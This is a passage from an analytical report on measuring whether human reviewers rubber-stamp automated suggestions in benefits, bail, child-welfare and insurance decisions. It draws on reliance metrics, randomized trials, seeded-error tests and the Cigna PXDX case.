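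An officer who signs every suggestion gives the claimant someone to complain to but little else. If the claimant asks why she was refused, the officer can say only that the system is usually right. The signature could even do harm if it makes the claimant or an appeal body think somebody weighed the evidence. Fok and Weld share this unease, writing that it is arguably naive to think people provide meaningful oversight when explanations merely induce blind trust. Yet they later suggest that, where rules require human judgment and the AI is better than people, explanations can help a person working with the AI match its performance, because explanations tend to make people trust it. That would raise accuracy, but it would also make officers more comfortable approving suggestions without checking them.

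An officer's sign-off can still serve a purpose when it does not improve accuracy, provided she can explain the decision, hear the claimant and change the result. If she can do none of these, the agency would probably do better to say openly that the decision is automated and move its staff to disputed cases and appeals.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice LSAT questions with recommended answers from an AI whose accuracy they had set close to that of people working alone. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw explanations for the AI's most confident answer, for its top two answers, or for one or two depending on the question. In every group, participants using the AI did better than people or the AI would have done alone, but explanations brought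 no significant improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely, because participants who saw them were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong than those who did not.

The reanalysis also shows that participants followed the AI more often than an ideal reviewer would, but this accounted for only a small part of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and participants captured only a small share of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people tell where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, rather than raise or lower their general trust in it. They accept that in practice a change aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

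The demanding benchmark partly accounts for the size of the discrimination loss. Every LSAT question has one right answer, so an ideal reviewer who knows how the questions turned out can always choose correctly between two conflicting answers. Real participants may have faced some questions they could not have settled, however carefully they thought. The grouped estimate partly addresses this problem. Discrimination was still the main source of loss there, though Guo and colleagues call the reliance loss "modest" in that version and "very minor" in the other.

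In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even someone who combined both sets of answers perfectly would have done little better than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues therefore consider the experiment poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. An agency should check whether its reviewers could improve on a system before it blames them for not doing so.

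Lai and Tan's participants had a lower discrimination loss when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of influential words. Their reliance loss was about the same in both cases. Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI was better than they were. It is unclear how it could, since the figure is the same for every review. Perhaps people who knew it thought harder before overriding the AI.

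In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made a prediction before they saw the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. If this result is right, making people commit to an answer first brings how often they follow the AI closer to the right level, but doesn't help them choose the right cases in which to follow it. However, in the paper's appendix, which uses the grouped estimate, the other group has the lower reliance loss, yet the appendix also states that all the conclusions held. One of these statements must be a mistake, so the result is weak support for asking officers to decide first.

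### Whether the definition ignores rejecting wrong advice

Campagner and colleagues object that the framework defines appropriate reliance as how often an ideal reviewer follows the AI when the two disagree. They argue that this covers adopting correct advice but omits rejecting incorrect advice, which is the other half of appropriate reliance.

In the three-office example, an appropriate reliance level of 70% means following the suggestion in 140 of the 200 disagreements and rejecting it in the other 60, so the definition implies a rate of rejection. Office B never rejects a wrong suggestion, and the framework captures this failure as a reliance loss of 100%.

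The objection does hold for the reliance level on its own. Suppose reviewers follow all 60 wrong suggestions and 80 of the 140 correct ones. Their reliance level is exactly 70%, but they get only 840 cases right. Their reliance loss is 0% and their discrimination loss is (960 − 840) ÷ 60, or 200%. Anyone who reports the reliance level without the discrimination loss would call this appropriate reliance.

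Campagner and colleagues also attribute to Guo a formula for appropriate reliance that divides correct switches by all cases. It gives 12.6% for Office A, 14.0% for Office B and 9.7% for Office C, so Office B ranks highest even though it accepts every suggestion. The objection would be fair against that formula, but the 2024 framework uses a different definition, which counts all the times the ideal reviewer follows the AI and divides by the number of disagreements. The framework does leave out the 40 shared errors, as do RAIR and RSR.

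### What each side adds to the other

An ideal reviewer gains from a suggestion only if it contains something she doesn't already know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this as

added value of a signal = best result with the existing decisions and the signal − best result with the existing decisions alone

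Here a signal is any piece of information, such as a payslip, a prediction or another person's decision. The "best result" is what an ideal decision-maker would achieve on average if she knew how often each combination of signals occurs with each outcome.

Suppose that the files give no clue and that the chances of being right are the same for "grant" and "refuse". The best result is 820 right decisions with the reviewers' initial judgments alone and 900 with the system's suggestions as well, so the suggestions add 80. When the two disagree, the suggestion is still more likely to be right. The best result with the suggestions alone is therefore also 900, and the reviewers' judgments add no right decisions even though they are right 82% of the time.

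Reviewers' judgments would add some right decisions if reviewers could signal when they were likely to be right. Suppose they marked themselves "sure" in 62 of the 200 disagreements and were right in 48 of these. Keeping the reviewer's answer in those 62 cases and the system's everywhere else gives 934 right decisions, as in Office A. The judgments and marks together then add 34 right decisions.

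To test the measure, the researchers asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with a model's prediction. They disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people couldn't interpret them. One model used all six facts and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to make the models about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But by their calculation, the six-fact model could reduce the error in people's own estimates by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the four-fact model.

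| Reduction in people's average error | Six-fact model | Four-fact model |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 6.2 points | 6.0 points |
| With the model's new information highlighted | 6.9 points | 5.3 points |

Guo and colleagues take these results as support for choosing models by how much new information they add. But the overall difference between the two models is tiny, and it seems to come entirely from the highlighting. Without highlights, people who saw the six-fact model's predictions improved by about 5.9 points, compared with about 6.3 for the four-fact model if the groups were of similar size. So the six-fact model, which had more to add, apparently helped people no more than the four-fact model unless highlights showed them where the new information was.

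The researchers also reanalysed a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. They calculated how much of the value of all the available information each set of judgments contained. The AI's predictions contained about 65%, people's unaided judgments 15%, and the judgments people made with the AI's help only 30%. Even with that help, participants lost more than half of the value available from the AI's predictions alone. For chest X-rays, each of five models provided information that radiologists' reports lacked, and the reports provided information that each model lacked. An ideal reader could therefore gain from having both, but the comparison doesn't show that radiologists would.

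### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer can misjudge how much a suggestion adds, especially when it draws on documents she has already read. Suppose an employer's letter makes "grant" four times as likely to be right as "refuse", and an income record makes "refuse" three times as likely as "grant". If the two documents are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of granting. The system has only the income record, and it suggests "refuse".

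The suggestion adds no new information, so the reviewer should still grant. But if she treats it as separate evidence, she counts the income record twice. The odds become 4 to 9, she switches to "refuse", and her chance of being right falls from 57% to 43%, even though the system's suggestion was a sensible reading of the record.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and model its effects. They define the benefit of a suggestion as the value it adds for an ideal user minus a penalty for how the real user handles it. In the benefits offices, if the files give no clue, the suggestions could add 80 right decisions to the reviewers' 820. Office C gains 56, so its penalty is 24. When the penalty exceeds the added value, people decide better without the suggestion.

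In their model, the outcome depends on how much of the system's information the reviewer already has, which they call overlap:

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the system improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Reviewer with suggestions, then system alone |
| Intermediate | Reviewer alone, then reviewer with suggestions, then system alone |
| High | Reviewer alone, then system alone |

With high overlap, showing the reviewer the suggestion is not the best choice at any stage. Using the system alone eventually becomes the best choice in all three rows, but only because reviewers in the model never get better at using suggestions. The model also scores only the quality of decisions, so it leaves out accountability and hearing the claimant.

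As evidence that people make this mistake, Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann and a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances. But the radiologists who read knee MRI scans tended to make the opposite error, giving suggestions too little weight.

Correlation neglect can also lead people to trust agreement too much. A manager in one of the three offices who knew only that reviewers are right 82% of the time and the system 90% might assume that their errors were independent. She would then expect both to be wrong in 18 of every 756 cases in which they agree, or 2.4%. They are actually both wrong in 40 of 800, or 5%, so skipping checks on agreed cases would let through about twice as many errors as she expected. Showing reviewers which documents the system used might reduce the double counting, since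 an officer who sees that a suggestion came only from the income record can tell that it adds nothing to her own reading of that record.

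## Finding out what reviewers would have decided without the suggestion

In live casework, the suggestion is usually on the screen when the reviewer opens the file, and the system stores only the suggestion and her final decision. These records are enough to calculate the agreement rate and, if somebody establishes the right answers, agreement when wrong. Calculating weight of advice, switch rate, RAIR or RSR also requires her initial judgment, which nobody recorded and which she may never have formed. Guo and colleagues also assume that the analyst has the prediction each person made before the suggestion appeared.

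Collecting more ordinary records doesn't show what reviewers would have decided without the suggestion, because different behavior can produce the same agreement rate. Office A's rate of 93.8% comes from reviewers who agree with the suggestion from the start in 80% of cases and switch to it in 69% of the rest. The rate would be the same if they agreed from the start in 90% of cases and switched in 38% of the rest, or if they agreed from the start in 93.8% and never switched. To tell these possibilities apart, an agency has to change what some reviewers see, or at least when they see it.

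### Asking for a judgment first

The most direct remedy is to use the experimenters' sequential design in live work. The case system hides the suggestion until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision, then locks that decision and shows the suggestion. The agency can then compute all four measures for each reviewer, although RAIR and RSR still require knowing the right answers. Claimants lose nothing, because the reviewer still sees every suggestion before making her final decision. The main drawback is the extra time this takes her.

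The method assumes that the first entry is a real judgment. A reviewer with forty files waiting could enter "grant" every time, then follow the suggestion. Her record would show poor unaided accuracy and a high switch rate, and an analyst might conclude that the system was saving her from many mistakes. To discourage this, the agency could make the first entry final in a small random share of cases, without showing the suggestion. She wouldn't know in advance which cases these were, so she would have a reason to take each one seriously.

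As in the experiments, asking people for their own decision before showing them a suggestion can itself change how much they rely on suggestions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that, among 199 online participants, designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendation. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) warns that such designs may also increase under-reliance.

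An agency can measure this side effect by asking for a first judgment in a random half of cases. Suppose Office A's reviewers accept 93.8% of suggestions when they decide first and 97% when they see the suggestion from the start. Suppose also that in both halves they would have agreed with 80% of suggestions without seeing them. Of the remaining 20%, they follow (93.8 − 80) ÷ 20, or 69%, when they decide first and (97 − 80) ÷ 20, or 85%, when they see the suggestion from the start. The recorded switch rate would then be 16 points lower than ordinary reliance.

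### Withholding suggestions at random

Alternatively, the system can produce a suggestion for every case but show it for only some, chosen at random. The two sets of cases are then alike on average, so any difference in decisions beyond chance comes from showing the suggestion. Reviewers don't have to enter anything extra.

If Office A hid half of its 1,000 suggestions, its reviewers would match about 80% of the hidden ones and 93.8% of the displayed ones, so displaying a suggestion raises agreement by 13.8 points. If seeing a suggestion never makes a reviewer reject an answer she would have chosen without it, the whole increase comes from the 20% of cases in which she would have disagreed, and the switch rate is 13.8 ÷ 20, or 69%. If the office also knows the correct answers, it can calculate RAIR and RSR in the same way. For example, if reviewers answer differently from 60% of the wrong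 suggestions when they can't see them and from 48% when they can, RSR is 48 ÷ 60, or 80%.

These are averages for the office, and they don't show which decisions the suggestions changed. Estimating them precisely also takes many cases. Each half contains only about 50 wrong suggestions, so the 95% confidence interval for that 12-point drop would run from a drop of 31 points to a rise of 7. A trial of 1,000 cases could easily fail to show that wrong suggestions mislead reviewers.

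Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, have run a trial of this kind. When an arrested person first appears in court, a judge can release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime from their age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which chance determined whether the judge received the assessment. Their counts give these percentages:

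| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with most of the recommendations even without seeing them. Showing judges the recommendations raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). If seeing a recommendation never made a judge decide against it, judges adopted the recommendation in about 19% of the cases they would otherwise have decided differently. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendations moved some decisions towards bail and others away from it. Someone who compared only the bail rates would have thought that judges ignored the tool.

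Other evidence also points to limited influence. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot closer to benefits work, in which caseworkers were randomly given access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it. An agency that worries about rubber-stamping may therefore find that its reviewers disregard suggestions instead.

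The method assumes that seeing suggestions in some cases doesn't affect decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible. It is less plausible in a benefits office, where officers who see half of the suggestions can learn what the system tends to suggest and apply that to the other half. The trial would then measure what officers now decide without a suggestion, not what they would have decided if the agency had never adopted the system. Starting the trial when the agency introduces the system reduces this problem.

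Hiding suggestions from reviewers may leave some claimants worse off. Office A's reviewers decide 82% of cases correctly on their own and 93.4% with suggestions, so hiding 500 suggestions would cause about 57 more wrong decisions, and hiding 50 would cause about six. If the suggestions did more harm than good, hiding them would protect claimants. The best justification for a trial is not knowing whether the suggestions help or harm, and that justification weakens as the results come in. Introducing suggestions gradually avoids some of this problem, because many claims would go without one in the early months anyway.

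### Comparing errors when only some outcomes are known

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the recommendations improved decisions. They counted it as a mistake to give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or to demand cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The second mistake can't be observed directly, because once the judge demands cash, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond.

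Random withholding makes it possible to calculate the change in invisible mistakes without knowing their number. Suppose each group contains 1,000 arrested people, with these invented results:

| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Signature bond, came to court | 600 | 610 | +10 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |

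The visible mistakes fall by 20. Because the groups were random, each should contain about the same number of people who would come to court on a signature bond. When judges saw the recommendation, they gave signature bonds to ten more of these people, so they must have demanded cash from ten fewer. Mistakes therefore fall by 30 in total, even though nobody knows how many of the 250 or the 260 would have come to court. The calculation also requires that arrested people don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing could change how they behave.

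In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly change the share of mistaken decisions, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have performed without a judge, although no case was decided that way. They could give only a range because, when a judge demanded cash and the tool would not have, they could not observe what the defendant would have done without that demand. Even so, they found that the tool alone would have made needless cash demands more often than the judges did. They present these results as an illustration of the method, since the data were interim.

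Under their definition of a mistake, demanding cash from a person who would miss court whatever the judge decided counts as correct, even though it prevents nothing. Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), separates these people from those whose misconduct a stricter decision would prevent, but this requires stronger assumptions.

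A benefits office could use the same arithmetic if it later verified the income of everyone it paid but never rechecked the people it refused. It would know how many grants in each group were right and how many were wrong. If showing suggestions led to ten more correct grants per 1,000 claims, it must also have led to ten fewer wrong refusals.

### Blind review by a second officer

An agency that doesn't want to withhold suggestions can ask a second officer to decide a random sample of the same cases. She receives each file as it stood when the first reviewer decided, but with the suggestion, the drafted letter and the first decision removed. If the case involved a drafted letter, she writes her own, which shows how much wording two officers would share without a draft.

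If the second officers are as good as Office A's reviewers, they will match the suggestion in about 80% of cases, compared with 93.8% for the first reviewers. Randomly withholding the suggestion would show the same 13.8-point difference. But the second officer's decision is a poor guide to what the first reviewer would have decided in a particular case, because two competent officers often disagree.

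Suppose Office A's reviewers would initially disagree with 200 of 1,000 suggestions and the second officers also disagree with 200, but only 120 of these are the same cases. Office A's reviewers switch to the suggestion in 69% of their disagreements, so they accept about 83 of the 120. They also accept the other 80 suggestions that the second officers reject, because they agreed with those from the start. An auditor would therefore find about 163 accepted suggestions that a second officer rejected, but the suggestion changed the first reviewer's mind in only about half of them. It would be unfair to accuse a reviewer of rubber-stamping based on one such case.

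The comparison assumes that both officers are similarly skilled and careful. The second officer may work faster because her answer won't affect the case, or more slowly because she knows it is an audit. She may also have learned to repeat the system's errors from seeing its suggestions in her own cases. Having a third officer decide some of the same files blind would show how much officers differ when they see no suggestion.

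Blind review takes about as much staff time as deciding the sampled cases again, but no claimant has to go without a suggestion. Some claimants may also benefit, because if the second officer reaches a different answer, someone can re-examine the file and correct a wrong decision, ideally before the letter goes out. An agency that found a wrong refusal this way and only counted it would be treating the claimant badly.

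### Planting errors without harming claimants

With seeded errors, the agency knows from the start which suggestions are wrong, so it doesn't have to wait for the right answers. It can measure the share of those errors that reviewers catch. But it can't tell what reviewers would have decided without the suggestions unless other officers decide the same test files without them, which shows how many files officers would get wrong anyway.

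Airports routinely run this kind of test. A system called threat image projection, which many countries require, inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into some of the X-ray images that baggage screening officers inspect. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports use it to improve detection and to identify officers who miss too many threats.

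The system exists because real threats are rare. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as large when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one, decide sooner that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects in the image. Some of this reluctance is sensible, since an ambiguous shape is probably harmless if almost every bag is. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, so experience doesn't remove it.

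Reading a benefits file differs from scanning an image, so the size of the effect won't carry over. But a reviewer who almost never finds a wrong suggestion has a similar reason to stop looking early, and a stronger one as the system becomes more accurate.

Planting many errors can change how vigilant reviewers are, which is what the errors are supposed to measure. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms, as would happen if people became more willing to report a target.

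If planted errors led Office A's reviewers to catch 70% of wrong suggestions instead of 48%, the signal detection model predicts that they would also overturn 51 correct suggestions instead of 14. The agency would report a higher catch rate that would not last after the test, and the extra wrong overrides would affect real claimants. The agency should count overrides of both correct and wrong suggestions during any test.

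Planting fewer errors reduces the distortion but gives less information. If one case in 100 has a planted error, the share of wrong suggestions in the example rises only from about 10% to 11%. With a system that is right 99% of the time, though, the same rate of planting would roughly double the share of wrong suggestions. At that rate, a reviewer who decides 100 cases a month sees 12 planted errors a year, and the margin of error on a 48% catch rate is about 28 points either way. For ten reviewers together, it is about 9 points.

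The tests also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, either because the image is flawed or because nobody would pack a bag that way. A benefits reviewer might similarly recognise a test file by an outdated form and check it more carefully than usual. Copies of suggestions that the agency has already corrected would probably be more convincing than invented errors.

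A projected gun exists only on the screen, so missing it endangers nobody. The closest equivalent in an agency is a copy of a closed claim that has a known right answer, with the names and dates changed and a wrong suggestion added. No claimant is waiting for the decision, but the case system should still block payments and letters for that reference number, and keep the test out of official statistics and the system's training data. Reviewers should know that tests occur, and should hear soon afterwards about any error they missed, so that they don't learn a false rule from it.

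Changing the suggestion on a live claim is much riskier. The agency would have to stop the signed decision, restore the original suggestion and have another officer decide the claim again before a decision went out. It would also have to check every outgoing decision against a list of planted errors and hold back any that failed the check. Even if all this worked, the claimant would wait longer for money she might need, so an agency should have a very good reason for not using closed claims.

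Seeding is easier to justify as a measurement than as a safeguard. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening. An agency that mainly wants to catch more errors may do better to spend its money on a second officer.

### When the system makes an unplanned error

Sometimes a technical fault introduces errors into the suggestions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied such a fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It occurred at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether a report of neglect or maltreatment needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores were wrong. As De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could ethically have introduced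 these errors on purpose.

They later recalculated the scores and compared cases in which workers had seen similar scores. If workers had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated these cases equally often, whether or not the displayed score was correct. But among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the second. Workers evidently used the call and the correct records, which were still available to them.

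This is good evidence against wholesale rubber-stamping. It doesn't establish that workers noticed which scores were wrong, because they may have ignored those scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's workers did the same, a displayed score of 11 to 15 could hardly have misled them. An average for the whole hotline could also hide a few workers who did follow the score blindly.

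Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, report that the fault depended partly on the features of the case. Families with understated scores may therefore have been at greater risk than even the corrected scores indicated. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the comparison can show that workers did not follow scores indiscriminately, but cannot by itself prove that they followed them too much.

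The evidence about the tool's high-risk flag is more worrying. The tool flagged a case when it predicted a very high risk that the child would be removed from home, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. The 2020 paper presents it as somewhat reassuring that workers investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. That difference suggests that workers could tell some mistaken flags from correct ones, but it doesn't show whether a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely, which would require a comparison with similar cases that had no flag.

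The 2022 paper makes this comparison. Workers seemed to investigate the 41 mistakenly flagged cases more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The increase in investigations was not significant at the paper's 1% threshold (p = 0.02). Even if the increase was real, the need for a supervisor's approval could have caused it as easily as belief in the score.

An agency can learn from such a fault only if it stores the score each worker saw and the inputs needed to recalculate it. Allegheny County and the researchers could not reproduce the fault, so they couldn't identify the earlier cases that would have received wrong scores. They therefore couldn't compare the decisions in those cases, made before workers had the tool, with decisions made by workers who saw a wrong score.

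### Estimating the hidden judgment with a model

A statistical model can estimate how often reviewers adopt a suggestion over their own judgement, even when they see it from the start, provided they also decide some cases without one. Researchers tried this in the image-classification experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed. Sixty people labelled 256 noisy images, with a classifier's suggestions in some blocks and without them in others.

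The model first uses the unaided answers to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty. Together these give *q*, the probability that this person would have labelled this image correctly alone. The model then assumes that people keep an answer when the suggestion matches it, and otherwise switch with probability *s*. When the suggestion is right, a person ends up right either by being right already or by switching:

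share of right final answers = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

Rearranging gives *s* = (share of right final answers − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*). In Office A, reviewers would be right without the suggestion in 760 of the 900 cases where it is correct (*q* = 84.4%), and their final answers are right in 886 (98.4%). So *s* is 14.0 ÷ 15.6, or 90%, which equals the office's RAIR.

To check the model, the researchers had another 75 people label each image before seeing the suggestion. These people's switching resembled what the model had estimated for the first group. In both groups, people followed the suggestion more often when they were unsure, when the classifier was confident and when it was more accurate overall, though the rates differed somewhat between the groups. A later model, *Mix and Match*, replaces the average person with several types of decision-maker, which would suit an office where some reviewers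 copy every suggestion and others rarely do.

This method places no burden on claimants beyond that of the unaided cases, but it depends heavily on estimating difficulty correctly. In the experiment, about 15 people labelled each image without help and about 45 with it. A benefits office normally decides each claim once, so an analyst has to guess a claim's difficulty from similar claims. Office A's unaided error rate is 18% overall but 40% on the claims with wrong suggestions. If the analyst used the overall rate for those claims, she would estimate that reviewers give up (52 − 18) ÷ 82, or 41%, of the correct judgments they would have made unaided, instead of 20%.

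## Review time, opened evidence and override records

Office B's reviewers accept every suggestion, and their decisions alone can't show whether they read the files first. An agency can investigate this by looking at how long reviewers spend on each case, which documents they open, which fields they check, what reasons they record and how often they refer cases to someone else. A case system can log most of this without extra work for the reviewers. But each measurement that suggests rubber-stamping also has an innocent explanation.

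| Measure | What rubber-stamping would look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | She signs within seconds | The case is easy, or she read the file yesterday |
| Documents opened | She signs without opening the payslips | The application alone settles the claim |
| Fields checked | She confirms only the fields the system forces her to confirm | The other fields don't matter for this claim |
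| Reasons recorded | She enters the same sentence every time | One rule decides most of her cases, and the office supplies standard wording |
| Escalations | She never refers a case | A specialist team takes the hard cases before they reach her |

Variation in review time between cases is often more informative than the average. An officer who spends 40 seconds on a simple claim and 15 minutes on one where the payslips contradict the application is evidently responding to what she reads, while an officer who spends three minutes on each may not be.

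### When review time is decisive

Review time can prove that an officer didn't examine a file, but only when it is too short for her to have opened it. If payslips take ten seconds to load and she signs after four, she didn't look at them in that session. A long review time proves much less, since the file may have been open while she was away from her desk.

Average review times can hide very short reviews. An officer who signs nine files in five seconds each and spends 20 minutes on the tenth averages about two minutes, the same as a colleague who spends two minutes on every file. The share of cases reviewed in less than the minimum plausible time would distinguish the two officers.

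The average review time reported at the American health insurer Cigna was short enough to show excessive reliance by itself. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PXDX, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. When they don't match, the system flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

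At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, at most one claim in 50 could have received a full minute, and only if the other 49 had taken no time at all. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each. So even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong, she can't have read the medical records behind most of these claims.

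The timing doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. Most of the denials may be correct if the list is medically sound, but the doctor's signature still wouldn't amount to a review.

ProPublica also followed one patient, Nick van Terheyden, whom Cigna refused to reimburse for a $350 vitamin D test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect a deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. An audit of recorded reasons might have counted the second doctor's bad reason as evidence of careful review because it referred to the patient's own records.

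Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. PXDX may well speed up many payments, but that doesn't explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds before denying it.

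The report prompted the House Energy and Commerce Committee to investigate, according to HealthLeaders. Two Cigna members also sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company had not given claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said it uses the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures. The complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure and describes the system in nearly the same words as ProPublica, so it adds little independent evidence of how the doctors worked.

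Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. An agency that collects review times to detect rubber-stamping could encourage it instead if managers use the same figures to reward output.

### How much checking is enough

In most offices, review times will be long enough for some examination, and the agency then needs to know how much checking to expect. Engineers call insufficient monitoring of an automated system "complacency". Moray and Inagaki (2000) object to inferring complacency from a missed fault, as investigators are tempted to do. They write that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect signals (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance).

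They argue that a person who monitors several instruments can't watch all of them at once, so even someone who divides her attention in the best possible way will miss some faults. To establish complacency, an investigator therefore has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have checked each instrument and show that the person being studied checked less often.

A similar standard for casework would weigh the cost of a check against what it is likely to achieve. An officer should open a document if

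chance that it reveals a wrong suggestion × value of correcting the decision > cost of checking

Suppose reading an employer's letter takes five minutes, and the agency considers it worth 600 minutes of staff time to correct a wrong decision. The letter is then worth reading if it has more than a 1 in 120 chance of revealing an error. If letters reveal errors in 1 in 40 claims from people with irregular hours and 1 in 1,000 claims from people on fixed salaries, an ideal officer reads every letter for the irregular-hours claims and none for the fixed-salary claims. She will miss about one error in every 1,000 fixed-salary claims, even though she is not complacent.

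Now suppose a colleague reads only half of the letters she should in 40 irregular-hours claims, one of which contains an error. She still has an even chance of finding it and finishing with a perfect record. Auditors who judged the officers by missed errors would blame the first and, half of the time, clear the second.

The calculation's weak point is its inputs. The 600 minutes is a judgment about how much a family's lost income matters, and a higher value would justify reading every letter. An agency that never checks fixed-salary claims also won't notice if errors in them become more common, so it would need to check some at random.

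### Measuring how much people check

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey turned this argument into an experimental measure in 2008, and two related experiments used versions of it. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid usually sounded an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. Participants could verify it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. Because every fault had known symptoms, the researchers could list the readings that someone should look at and calculate

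verification score = listed readings that the participant opened ÷ all listed readings

After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. In the original experiment, 21% of participants followed it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 74% of the 23 participants followed a diagnostic aid's wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, participants had opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. Those who later caught the error had opened 89%, compared with 49% for those who missed it. How much participants checked while the aid was right therefore gave some indication of who would catch its mistake.

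The aid also failed to sound the alarm for two faults. Participants who noticed the first of these faults had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. The experiment had only 23 participants and could easily have failed to detect a real difference, but the result fits Moray and Inagaki's warning against inferring poor monitoring from a missed fault.

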